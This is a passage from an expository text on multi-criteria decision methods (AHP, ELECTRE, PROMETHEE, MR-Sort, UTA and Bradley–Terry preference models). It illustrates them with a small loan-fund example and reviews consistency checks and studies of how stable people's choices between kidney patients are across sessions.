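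The numbers used to code people's judgments can change the ranking. Mazurek and Calvo describe a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 possible features of the planned Gateway space station in pairs, marking only whether one was more important, less important or equally important. NASA coded "more important" as 2. Mazurek and Calvo tried other codes on the first six features. With a code of 2, the eigenvector method ranks trash removal just above a table (weights of 0.163 and 0.162). With a code of 6, it ranks the table above trash removal (0.147 and 0.137), although the astronauts' answers are the same.

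The geometric mean cannot reverse the order of the criteria in this way, because raising every answer to the power k raises every weight to the power k before rescaling, which preserves their order. The ranking of the applicants can still change, though. Squaring all the manager's answers raises repayment's weight to 0.717 and puts A first, while taking their square roots lowers it to 0.436 and puts B first.

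The scale's upper limit of 9 can also force people to give inconsistent answers. Someone who rates one criterion 3 times as important as a second, and the second 5 times as important as a third, would have to rate the first 15 times as important as the third to be consistent. Lootsma, in *Scale Sensitivity and Rank Preservation in a Multiplicative Variant*, argues that the standard scale creates inconsistencies that aren't in the person's mind, and replaces it with geometric scales. Saaty, in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1999), groups similar items into clusters, which extends the scale beyond 9.

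### Preserving the order of judgments

Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008), in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, argue that weights should reflect the order of a person's judgments. If someone says that the first item is preferred to the second more strongly than the third is to the fourth, then w₁/w₂ should be larger than w₃/w₄ whenever some set of weights can satisfy all such conditions. The loan fund's weights meet this requirement, since the answer of 3 corresponds to a ratio of 3.30 and both answers of 2 correspond to a ratio of 1.82.

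In one of Saaty's own examples, the eigenvector weights reverse the order of two judgments. The example compares the wealth of seven countries, and the weights are close to their actual shares of gross national product. The matrix rates the United States over the Soviet Union at 4 and Japan over France at 3, but the weights give ratios of 1.86 and 2.37. Bana e Costa and Vansnick found another set of weights that preserves the order of all the judgments.

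Korhonen (2008), in *Setting "Condition of Order Preservation" Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, replies that the condition assumes only direct judgments matter. Saaty's matrix, for example, rates the United States at 5 and the Soviet Union at 3 relative to Japan, which implies a ratio of only 5/3, or 1.67, between the United States and the Soviet Union. Comparisons through the other four countries imply ratios between 1.2 and 1.3. The direct judgment of 4 is far higher than all of these, so the eigenvector method was right to discount it. Saaty had acknowledged in 1977 that inconsistent judgments need not keep their order.

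Korhonen's argument works well for estimating a fact such as national wealth. It is weaker when the manager's direct answer may be the view she most wants the rule to follow, and a violation is then a reason to show her both the answer and the weights.

Sometimes no weights can satisfy the condition. In another of Bana e Costa and Vansnick's examples, a person's answers require both

w₁/w₃ > w₂/w₄ and w₃/w₄ > w₁/w₂.

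Multiplying the two inequalities gives w₁/w₄ > w₁/w₄, which is impossible. These answers still have a consistency ratio of 0.03, well below AHP's usual limit of 0.10, so an analyst who relied on that ratio alone would not ask the person to reconsider them.

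## Sorting and ranking cases with outranking methods

Reward models, UTA and AHP all give each applicant a score. Outranking methods instead compare applicants in pairs, which limits how far a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. One applicant *outranks* another if there is enough support for the claim that the first is at least as good as the second. If neither outranks the other, the two are *incomparable*.

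### Why Roy rejected full compensation

Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, developed the first outranking method, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. Roy (1991), in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods*, objects that a value function always ranks one case above the other or treats them as equal. Decision-makers may hesitate between "a is better" and "b is better" because their convictions conflict or the data are imprecise, and the analyst may not know what the decision-maker thinks. Incomparability records this hesitation and differs from indifference, which requires positive reasons to treat two cases as equivalent.

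Roy also objected to unlimited compensation. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this compensation with two options scored out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher weighted sum, 8.125 to 8.100, because its three leads of about one point together outweigh a deficit of 3.1 points. Raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the result. Anyone who accepts the exchange rates between criteria has no reason to reject either result, but a weighted sum gives no way to express that a deficit of 3.1 is unacceptable.

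### Concordance and thresholds

ELECTRE works like a vote among the criteria. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, recommends reading each weight as a number of votes. The *concordance index* c(a, b) is the total weight of the criteria on which a is at least as good as b, where the weights sum to 1. Case a outranks b if c(a, b) reaches a *cutting level* and no criterion vetoes the claim. Roy suggests a cutting level between 3/5 and 4/5.

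The table shows the support for each row's applicant over each column's applicant, using the loan fund's original weights of 0.5 for repayment, 0.3 for hardship and 0.2 for waiting.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | – |

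A is better than B on repayment, and B is better than A on hardship and waiting, so each has support of 0.5 for outranking the other. This is below the cutting level of 0.6, so they are incomparable. Only four of the ten pairs reach that level: A outranks D, B outranks C and E, and E outranks C. ELECTRE I, the simplest version, would shortlist A and B because neither outranks the other and together they outrank C, D and E.

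Since only the order on each criterion matters, the weights don't depend on the range of the scale. Measuring repayment over 0 to 100% instead of 60 to 100% put E first in the weighted sum, but it doesn't change the outranking result. The drawback is that B's one-point lead over E on hardship counts for as many votes as a six-point lead would.

Two thresholds reduce this problem. A deficit up to the *indifference threshold* q counts as no deficit, so the criterion still gives its full vote. Beyond the *preference threshold* p it gives none, and between the two it gives a fraction of its vote:

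(p − deficit) / (p − q).

Suppose the fund sets q at 2 percentage points of repayment and p at 7. D is five points behind A, so D gets 40% of repayment's 0.5 votes, or 0.2. This raises D's support over A from 0.3 to 0.5, which is still below the cutting level. Both thresholds are zero in the examples below unless stated otherwise.

### Vetoes

A *veto threshold* v is the largest deficit on a criterion that good values on other criteria can offset. Suppose the manager decides that nobody should outrank an applicant who has waited more than five weeks longer. E has waited six weeks longer than B, so B no longer outranks E, despite support of 0.8. E doesn't outrank B either, because its support is only 0.2, so the two become incomparable and the shortlist grows to A, B and E. A higher repayment probability or hardship score for B would not lift the veto.

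ELECTRE III makes the veto gradual. Each criterion has a *discordance index* d, which is 0 up to the preference threshold and 1 from the veto threshold upwards. In between,

d = (deficit − p) / (v − p).

The *credibility* of the claim that a outranks b equals c(a, b), multiplied by (1 − d) / (1 − c) for every criterion on which d exceeds c. For the claim that B outranks E, a preference threshold of two weeks and a veto threshold of seven weeks give d = 0.8, which doesn't exceed c, so credibility stays at 0.8. Lowering the veto threshold to 6.5 weeks reduces credibility to 0.44, and lowering it to six weeks reduces credibility to 0. Even with a gradual veto, credibility can therefore depend heavily on a threshold that the manager may know only roughly.

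### Turning pairs into a ranking

ELECTRE III builds one ranking from the top down and another from the bottom up, then combines them. A simplified version for the fund, without the veto, scores each applicant by the number of remaining applicants she outranks minus the number who outrank her. In the top-down ranking, B comes first with a score of 2, followed by A and E tied, then C and D tied. In the bottom-up ranking, C comes last with −2, with D and E tied above her, and A and B tied at the top. One applicant finishes above another if she is at least as high in both rankings and higher in one. The final order is B, A, E, D, C. If the two rankings had put a pair in opposite orders, the pair would have stayed incomparable.

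PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, always produces a complete ranking in its second version. The analyst first chooses a function for each criterion that turns a lead into a degree of preference from 0 to 1. The weighted sum of these degrees, π(a, b), measures the overall preference for a over b. Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *Recent developments in sensitivity analysis for PROMETHEE methods*, define the flows for n cases as

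φ⁺(a) = Σ π(a, b) / (n − 1)

φ⁻(a) = Σ π(b, a) / (n − 1)

φ(a) = φ⁺(a) − φ⁻(a),

where each sum runs over all the other cases. If any lead counts as full preference, the fund's values of π are the same as in the concordance table.

| Applicant | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.475 | 0.525 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.450 | 0.550 | −0.10 |
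| C | 0.400 | 0.600 | −0.20 |

The choice of preference function determines how much compensation PROMETHEE allows. If preference instead increases linearly over the whole range of each criterion, the net flows rank the applicants exactly as the weighted sum does (B, D, A, E, C). PROMETHEE has no veto. Roy considered the method related to his own approach but did not regard its relations as outranking relations in the strict sense.

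A net flow can hide how balanced the comparisons were. *Evaluating the PROMETHEE II ranking quality* (Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet, 2026) measures the share of pairwise preferences that an analyst could remove without changing any net flow. For the fund, this share is 82%, because six of the ten pairs are tied at 0.5 each.

Comparing every pair of cases would be slow when there are many. Calders and Van Assche's *PROMETHEE is Not Quadratic* shows how to compute exact net flows by sorting the cases first, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of cases.

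### Rank reversal and intransitivity

If C and E withdraw their applications, the net flows become 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for D. A overtakes B even though neither has changed, because B had been ahead only due to its strong results against C and E. The simplified ELECTRE III procedure also puts A first. Critics found the same kind of rank reversal in AHP. De Smet warns that rank reversal could allow manipulation, and proposes ranking many random samples of the alternatives and combining the results.

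Figueira and colleagues reply that a reversal shows that the comparison was never robust. The example partly supports them, since A and B were incomparable before the ranking procedure put them in order. Reversals in PROMETHEE are also limited to cases with similar net flows (Mareschal, De Smet and Nemery De Bellevaux, 2008; Verly and De Smet, 2013). Dejaegere and De Smet (2022) tightened this limit, which ruled out reversals for many more pairs in real datasets. But applicants with similar net flows are often the ones competing for the last loan. If the fund has only one loan, B could fairly object to losing it because two other people withdrew.

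Outranking can also be intransitive. If three criteria have equal weights, X can beat Y on two of them, Y can beat Z on two, and Z can beat X on two. Figueira and colleagues consider this a weakness only for people who insist that preferences must be transitive. That is reasonable when people use the method to support a discussion, but a fund with one loan to give still needs a way to break the cycle.

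### Sorting against fixed boundaries

ELECTRE TRI avoids both problems by comparing each case only with fixed boundaries between classes, not with other cases. Suppose the boundary of the fund's upper class is 80% repayment, five points of hardship and five weeks of waiting.

| Applicant | Criteria that reach the boundary | Support | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repayment | 0.5 | Lower |
| B | All three | 1.0 | Upper |
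| C | Hardship, waiting | 0.5 | Lower |
| D | Repayment, hardship | 0.8 | Upper |
| E | Hardship, waiting | 0.5 | Lower |

Only B and D reach the cutting level of 0.6, so they are the only applicants admitted by the usual "pessimistic" procedure, which puts a case in the highest class whose lower boundary it outranks. The "optimistic" procedure keeps a case out of a class only if the boundary is strictly preferred to it. The boundary also has support of just 0.5 against A, C and E, so it is incomparable with them and the optimistic procedure admits all five applicants. The choice of procedure therefore determines whether applicants with mixed records are admitted.

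The table doesn't use indifference, preference or veto thresholds, so it is also an example of MR-Sort (majority rule sorting), a simpler form of ELECTRE TRI. An applicant enters the upper class if the weights of the criteria on which she reaches the boundary add up to at least the cutting level. Here the rule amounts to "at least 80% repayment, and either five points of hardship or five weeks of waiting". Staff can check that sentence more easily than three weights. It also shows that the repayment criterion has become compulsory, because the other two criteria together have only half the total weight, which is below the cutting level.

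Like any rule with cut-offs, this one assigns classes abruptly. One more week of waiting would move A to the upper class, while a rise in A's hardship from two points to four would not change its class.

### Setting the parameters by asking

Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, counts 3n + np + 1 parameters in ELECTRE TRI for n criteria and p classes. With three criteria and three classes, ELECTRE TRI has 19 parameters, or 28 if the thresholds vary between boundaries, while MR-Sort has 10. De Smet, in *PROMETHEE methods*, says that PROMETHEE needs at most 3n − 1 parameters, which is eight for the fund's three criteria.

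The card method, which Jean Simos devised and José Figueira and Roy later revised, is a common way to set the weights. The manager writes each criterion on a card, puts the cards in order from least to most important and inserts blank cards where she sees a wider gap. She then estimates how many times more important the top criterion is than the bottom one. Suppose her order is waiting, hardship, a blank card, repayment, and she sets the ratio at 2.5. There are three steps from waiting to repayment, so each adds (2.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. The values are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, which give weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

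Ersek Uyanık notes that Siskos and Tsotsolas raised concerns about the method's robustness in 2015. Few people could defend a ratio of exactly 2.5, but here any ratio from 1.5 to 4.9 produces the same classes and outranking relation, because the same combinations of criteria reach 0.6. At a ratio of 5, repayment's weight becomes 0.6 and repayment alone decides every case. Bouyssou points out that the exact weights don't matter as long as they separate the winning combinations from the losing ones. They matter more in AHP, where small changes to one answer changed which applicant came first.

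Ersek Uyanık objects to any question about importance, because the meaning of a weight depends on the model. She prefers to ask which combinations of criteria are sufficient, for example whether an applicant who reaches the boundary on hardship and waiting but not repayment belongs in the upper class. This is practical only for a few criteria, because the number of possible sets of sufficient combinations grows from 168 for four criteria to about 2.4 trillion for seven.

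Analysts usually set indifference and preference thresholds from the precision of the data. If repayment forecasts are often wrong by three points, a three-point lead shouldn't count for much. Roy argues that a threshold above zero is often less arbitrary than zero. To set a veto, Bouyssou suggests describing two imaginary applicants to the manager. The first is better on everything except waiting, where the second leads by the widest plausible gap. If the manager accepts that the first is at least as good overall, waiting needs no veto. Otherwise the analyst narrows the gap until the manager accepts.

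### Learning the parameters from sorted examples

The manager could instead sort some past applicants into classes and let a computer find parameters that reproduce her decisions. Finding all the parameters of ELECTRE TRI at once is a hard nonlinear problem, so researchers often fix some and infer the rest. Figueira and colleagues report experiments in which the boundaries and thresholds were already known, and about two examples per criterion were enough to infer the weights and cutting level, which would be about six examples for the fund.

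Learning the boundaries as well takes more data. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues, 2021) uses integer programming to find the boundaries, weights and cutting level that put the most examples in the right class. For each example and criterion, a binary variable records whether the example reaches the boundary. With 200 examples from simulated decision-makers, two classes and four to nine criteria, the learned models classified about 93% of new cases correctly. This was a favourable test because the simulated decision-makers never made mistakes.

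The typical run took less than four seconds when the input specified whether higher or lower values were better on each criterion. When the program had to infer this for four of nine criteria, only 28 of 100 runs finished within an hour. For larger problems, researchers turn to heuristics, which are faster but may miss the best model. *Electre Tree* (2020) lists several, including genetic algorithms.

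Minoungou and colleagues also fitted MR-Sort to the records of 898 patients whom doctors had assessed before anaesthesia. The program ran for more than 40 hours and reproduced 99.4% of the classifications it was fitted to. The fitted model gave respiratory failure a weight of 0.88 and blood glucose a weight of 0.03, but its cutting level was 0.98, so failing on either one is enough to keep a patient out of the healthier class. A patient who fails only on glucose has support of 0.97. Because the weights alone understate the importance of glucose, anyone who publishes learned weights from such a model should publish the sufficient combinations with them.

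### What a veto adds to a reward model

In the fund's weighted sum, a six-week deficit in waiting lowers an applicant's score by 0.06 points, which 4.8 percentage points of repayment or two points of hardship can offset. To stop the other criteria from ever offsetting six weeks, the fund would have to give waiting a weight of at least 0.77. Waiting would then dominate most other comparisons too, including those where the gap is only a week or two. That weight would also put E above B, whereas the veto only stops B from outranking E.

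A weighted sum can't reproduce the MR-Sort rule either. The rule admits one applicant with 80% repayment, five points of hardship and no waiting, and another with 80% repayment, no hardship and five weeks of waiting. A weighted sum that admits both must also admit an applicant halfway between them, with 80%, 2.5 points and 2.5 weeks, and anyone better on all three criteria. But the rule rejects one such applicant, with 100%, four points and four weeks. The difference doesn't show up among the fund's five applicants, because a weighted sum with a limit of 0.54 also selects B and D.

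More flexible reward models can recover rules with fixed boundaries. A decision tree needs three splits to represent the fund's rule. An additive model whose curves can jump can match the rule exactly by adding 0.5 for reaching 80% repayment, 0.3 for reaching five points of hardship and 0.2 for reaching five weeks. When the boundary is fixed, a large penalty below some minimum acts as a veto. The model needs interaction terms only when weights can't describe which combinations of criteria are sufficient, as in "the first and second criteria, or the third and fourth, but no other pair".

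A veto between two applicants is harder to recover. Any score, whether from a weighted sum, a tree or a neural network, puts one applicant at least as high as the other, so it can't leave B and E incomparable, but a model that takes both applicants as inputs can. In *Variable Consistency Dominance-Based Rough Set Approach to Preference Learning in Multicriteria Ranking*, Szeląg, Greco and Słowiński learn if–then rules from pairwise comparisons, and such rules can represent outranking relations as well as value functions. The rules produce a network of preferences between pairs, so, as in ELECTRE III, an analyst needs another procedure to turn it into a ranking.

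A model can learn a veto only from examples where the veto changed the answer, and a few hundred answers may contain very few of those. Single trees also predicted people's choices between kidney patients less accurately than logistic regression. A small fund would do better to ask its staff directly which deficits are unacceptable. It can keep the weighted sum for ordinary comparisons and send any case that triggers a veto to a person for review.

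## Checking whether answers are consistent and stable

All four methods can turn muddled answers into a rule that looks sound. Before relying on the rule, an analyst can check whether the answers contradict each other or the model, and whether the person would give the same answers on another day.

These problems can occur separately. If the loan fund's manager ranks B above D, D above A, and A above B, her answers contradict each other because no ranking fits all three. If she ranks D above E, E above B, and B above A, her answers are consistent, but no weighted sum can reproduce that ranking. She may also give one coherent ranking on Monday and a different coherent one on Friday.

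### The consistency ratio in AHP

AHP has a standard check for contradictions between ratio judgments. With n criteria and a largest eigenvalue of λ, the consistency index (CI) and consistency ratio (CR) are

CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

CR = CI / RI.

RI, the random index, is the average CI of matrices filled at random with values from Saaty's scale. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) lists it as 0.58 for three criteria, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five. Saaty's rule is to accept a ratio of up to 0.1 and otherwise ask the person to reconsider. The manager's AHP answers (2, 3 and 2) give a matrix with a largest eigenvalue of 3.009 and a ratio of 0.008, so they pass.

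Suppose she says that repayment is twice as important as hardship, hardship twice as important as waiting, and waiting twice as important as repayment.

| | Repayment | Hardship | Waiting | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Hardship | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Waiting | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |

Every row has the same total, so equal weights solve the eigenvector equation, with λ = 3.5. The index is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 and the ratio is 0.25 / 0.58, or about 0.43. Her answers are about 43% as inconsistent as random answers are on average. An analyst who saw only the three equal weights might conclude that the manager cares equally about all three criteria.

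Some inconsistency is unavoidable, because the scale has only 17 values and people have to round. Of the roughly 24 million ways to fill in a matrix for four items, only 343 are perfectly consistent.

### The 10% rule and its critics

Saaty first applied the limit of 0.1 to the index itself, and Obata and Shiraishi point out that this limit had no theoretical basis. Saaty later divided the index by the random index to make matrices of different sizes comparable, but kept the same limit. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) lists several critics of the threshold, including Vargas, who warned in 2008 of errors in associating randomness with inconsistency.

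It is also unclear whether a limit of 0.1 is equally strict for matrices of different sizes. Suppose the fund adds two criteria that the manager considers equally important, and she rates repayment, hardship and waiting as three times as important as each new one. Her answers still contain the cycle, but the ratio falls from 0.43 to 0.07, which passes.

Obata and Shiraishi propose that an index should equal the average of the values it takes when the analyst leaves out each criterion in turn. An index that averages over all triples of criteria meets this condition. For each triple, it calculates x + 1/x − 2, where x is the answer for i over j times the answer for j over k, divided by the answer for i over k. The manager's cycle scores 6.1 on its own, but the average for all five criteria is only 0.9. Since this index also dilutes the cycle, an analyst who wants to find cycles should look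 for them directly.

The rule can also be lenient about large disagreements. In an example from *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (Ágoston and Csató, 2025), a person compares four items but leaves out two of the six comparisons. Three of the answers together imply that the first item is 16 times as good as the last, but when comparing the two directly, the person answered 5 times. The ratio is 0.093 if the random index depends only on how many answers are missing, and 0.107 if it also depends on which ones are missing. The second calculation is more exact, and it narrowly rejects the answers. Ágoston and Csató suggest that software check the ratio after each answer, so that people can correct mistakes immediately.

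### Why a low ratio is not enough

A manager who answers "equal" to every question gets a perfect ratio of zero, whether she has thought about them or just wants to finish early. Someone who has the wrong range of repayment in mind throughout can also be perfectly consistent. Even accurate, nearly consistent answers may not determine who gets the loan. If the manager's other two answers stay at 2, her answer for repayment over waiting can be anything from 2 to 9 without pushing the ratio over the limit, but which of three applicants ranks first depends on where in that range it falls.

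The fitted weights can also contradict answers that pass the consistency check. In *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019) simulated people's judgments by multiplying each ratio of known weights by a random error. When the consistency index was below 0.10, the fitted weights still reversed about 10% of the judgments, giving the lower weight to the item that the simulated person had judged more important. Above that limit, they reversed between 13 and 19%, depending on the number of items. Many of these reversals probably involved nearly equal items, since the simulated judgments could be arbitrarily close to 1.

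Sometimes the fitting method reverses the order of a person's judgments. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation*, give an example with four items and a consistency ratio of 0.038. The person judges item 1 to be worth 4 times as much as item 3, and item 3 to be worth 5 times as much as item 4, but the eigenvector weights imply ratios of 3.57 and 3.40, which reverses their order. Other weights preserve the order of all six judgments. One set makes item 1 worth 64 times as much as item 4, although the person said 9. Another makes it worth about 12 times as much, so an analyst who wants to preserve the order should also check how far the weights depart from the stated ratios.

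Software can lower the ratio by changing answers. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (2013) describes how to find the smallest number of answers to change. For the manager's cycle, reversing any one answer lowers the ratio to 0.05, but each reversal makes a different criterion the most important. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one reversal over another, so the analyst has to ask her which answer to change.

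### When no value function fits

UTA can reveal a conflict that isn't visible in the answers themselves. Suppose the manager says "B over A" and "D over E", and then adds "E over B". Together these answers rank the applicants D, E, B, A. But with a weighted sum, her first two answers imply that B beats E, as the section on UTA explains. So no weighted sum fits all three answers, and a linear programme that requires all three is infeasible. UTA's usual programme includes error terms, so it would still return a function, and the only sign of the conflict would be a total error above zero.

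The three answers form a minimal conflicting set, because withdrawing any one of them makes the other two compatible. The analyst can show the manager what withdrawing each answer would imply.

| Answer withdrawn | What the remaining answers imply |
|---|---|
| "B over A" | Hardship has a weight of at most 0.143 |
| "D over E" | Waiting has a weight of at least 0.250 |
| "E over B" | Waiting has a weight of at most 0.242 |

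The manager of a hardship fund might reject the first option as soon as she sees it. She could instead keep all three answers and drop the weighted sum, since the function with thresholds in the section on UTA matches her ranking exactly. The analyst should ask whether she recognises those thresholds before asking her to withdraw an answer.

With more answers, an algorithm is needed to find the possible repairs. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, consider a person who adds statements one at a time until a new one makes the system infeasible. Withdrawing the new statement always restores feasibility. To find alternatives, their method keeps the new statement and gives each older one a switch that can turn it off. An integer programme then finds the smallest set of older statements to turn off. The analyst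 adds a constraint that rules out this set and solves again, repeating until no solutions remain or the sets become too large to be useful.

In an example from Mousseau and colleagues, an eighth statement conflicts with seven earlier ones. The decision-maker can resolve the conflict by withdrawing statement 8, statements 1 and 2, statements 2 and 3, or statements 3 to 6. Mousseau and colleagues include the options that withdraw several statements because someone may prefer to give up two unimportant statements rather than one important one. They leave the choice to the decision-maker and expect her to learn about her preferences by comparing the options.

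### Conflicting examples and robust conclusions in outranking

The same approach works when people sort examples into classes. Suppose the manager puts E in the upper class and C in the lower one. Under the fund's MR-Sort rule, both reach the boundary on hardship and waiting but not on repayment, so no weights can separate them. Raising the waiting boundary from five weeks to ten would separate them, because C has waited six weeks and E has waited 16.

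A conflict with dominance is more serious. Applicant F, from the section on AHP, is worse than E on all three criteria. If the manager puts F in a higher class than E, no rule that respects the agreed directions can reproduce her decisions, whatever its weights and boundaries. Either she has made a mistake, or she knows something about F that isn't in the table.

*Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2006) lets people loosen an example instead of deleting it, for instance by changing "fund now" to "fund now or review", and say how confident they are in each example. In the paper's illustration, a person sorts 11 cases into five classes using seven criteria, and no combination of weights and cutting level reproduces the person's classification. There are 11 minimal repairs. One of the smallest loosens five of the 11 examples,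 and changes one of them from "class 1" to "class 1, 2, 3 or 4", which is almost the same as deleting it. No repair loosens only the examples in which the person has least confidence, but five repairs leave the one "absolutely confident" example unchanged. When a repair has to change nearly half the examples, an analyst should question whether the model is suitable before questioning the person's judgments.

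Even when the examples are compatible, many sets of parameters may fit them. Dias, Mousseau and colleagues, in *An aggregation/disaggregation approach to obtain robust conclusions with ELECTRE TRI*, look for conclusions that don't require fixing the parameters. Suppose the manager will say only that repayment's weight is between 0.35 and 0.5 and hardship's is between 0.3 and 0.4, with the rest going to waiting. At a cutting level of 0.6, B and D are always in the upper class and A is always in the lower one. C and E enter the upper class only if repayment's weight is 0.4 or less. The fund can therefore decide three of the five cases without more precise weights.

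### How a noise term can hide contradictions

Fitting a reward model doesn't produce such a warning. If the manager's only answers are the cycle B over D, D over A, and A over B, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three applicants equal scores. Each answer then has a probability of 0.5, and the whole cycle has a probability of 0.125. These are the same probabilities as for three coin tosses, although she may have had a firm reason for every answer.

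Repeating the questions can distinguish these explanations. If the manager compared each of the three pairs five times and chose by tossing a coin, she would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of answering every pair the same way all five times. If she repeats the cycle each time, the analyst can rule out noise and look for a criterion that is missing or that she uses only when two applicants differ enough on it.

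Counting cycles also helps if the questions share applicants. Three comparisons among three applicants have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so someone answering at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples. If the manager compares all five applicants in pairs, there are ten triples, and random answers would give 2.5 cycles on average. But if every question uses two new applicants, as random questions usually do, there are no triples to check. The analyst then has to test whether any value function of a given form fits all the answers, as in UTA.

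Analysts can also include questions in which one option dominates the other, such as E against F. A wrong answer suggests that the person wasn't paying attention or that the analyst has misunderstood a criterion. Because these questions involve no trade-off, answering them correctly proves little.

The analyst can test for lack of fit by comparing the model's accuracy with the person's consistency. If the manager gives her usual answer 95% of the time when she sees a pair again, but the model predicts only 75% of her answers to similar pairs, noise can't explain most of the errors. The model probably has the wrong form or lacks a criterion.

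### The kidney comparisons repeated over ten sessions

Kyle Boerstler and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the kidney study in which many participants' weights shifted between days. They ran two studies with people recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two patients, and six of those choices appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only people who gave at least half of the 600 answers, which left 19 of 30 in one study and 52 of 82 in the other.

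In the larger study, the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. For the three easy pairs, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The table shows the other three pairs, with the values for the two patients separated by a slash.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 / 20 | 10 / 20 | 5 / 10 |
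| Elderly dependents | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Years waiting | 5 / 7 | 5 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 10 / 30 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 30 |
| Body weight | Normal / overweight | Underweight / obese | Normal / obese |
| Share of answers for each patient | 63% / 37% | 53% / 47% | 72% / 28% |
| Answers that matched the person's usual choice | 85.8% | 86.4% | 87.9% |

On the hard pairs, 12 to 14% of answers therefore departed from the person's usual choice. Two answers from the same person to the same hard pair would differ more often, about one time in five, because either could be the unusual one. This inconsistency also limits how accurate a model can be, since even one that always predicted a person's usual choice would be right only 86 to 88% of the time on these pairs.

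Some participants always gave the same answer to a hard pair, while others chose each option equally often. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. In the smaller study, only one pair divided participants as much as the researchers had intended, and 10% of answers to that pair differed from the participant's usual choice.

Boerstler and colleagues tested three possible causes of unstable answers and found evidence against each. Unusual answers took longer than usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on pair 2, which suggests that haste was not the cause. Slips of the mouse are also unlikely, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. The number of features to compare doesn't seem to explain the instability either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, just like the hard ones, and people's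 answers to it were 99% stable.

The third explanation, that people waver on close calls, had the most support. For each participant, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard pairs, people with larger gaps were more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers fitted each model to all of that person's answers, including the unstable ones. Someone who keeps changing her answer to a pair tends to get a small gap for that pair.

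Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs. Models of the same person from different days agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Fitting a model to only 60 answers causes some disagreement, so they repeated the analysis with simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models of the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of pairs. They take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that real participants changed how they decided. This evidence is weak because agreement would also fall below 88.6% for a person whose weights never change but who answers close calls at random.

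The participants were mostly American and had no personal stake in the decisions, so doctors or patients might answer more or less consistently.

### A larger follow-up

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more people and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Participants compared patients on eight features. Depending on the pair, 6 to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, and answers were less stable on pairs with more trade-offs. These figures are close to the original ones.

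The follow-up also avoids the circularity in the test of close calls by estimating each person's weights from the unrepeated questions. People's answers were still less stable on pairs with a small gap. People who used more features also gave less stable answers.

Models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This trend is better evidence that some people's preferences changed, because constant noise wouldn't produce it, but the effect is small.

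Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median by how stable their answers were, and again by how stable their fitted models were. A Bradley–Terry model with a neural network, fitted to each person separately, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since unstable people's test answers are also harder to predict. But in three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also became more frequent in sessions further from the one used for fitting. A fund that elicits weights once and uses them for years should therefore ask again from time to time, particularly if the manager's answers varied at the start.

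### Telling a change of mind from noise

The participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired, which would favor the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

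Thinking about the reasons for an answer can change it. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about donated kidneys, two people changed their minds about whether dependents should count when the interviewer asked them why. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found herself using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. An analyst who treated these changes as noise would average people's earlier answers with the more considered ones that replaced them.

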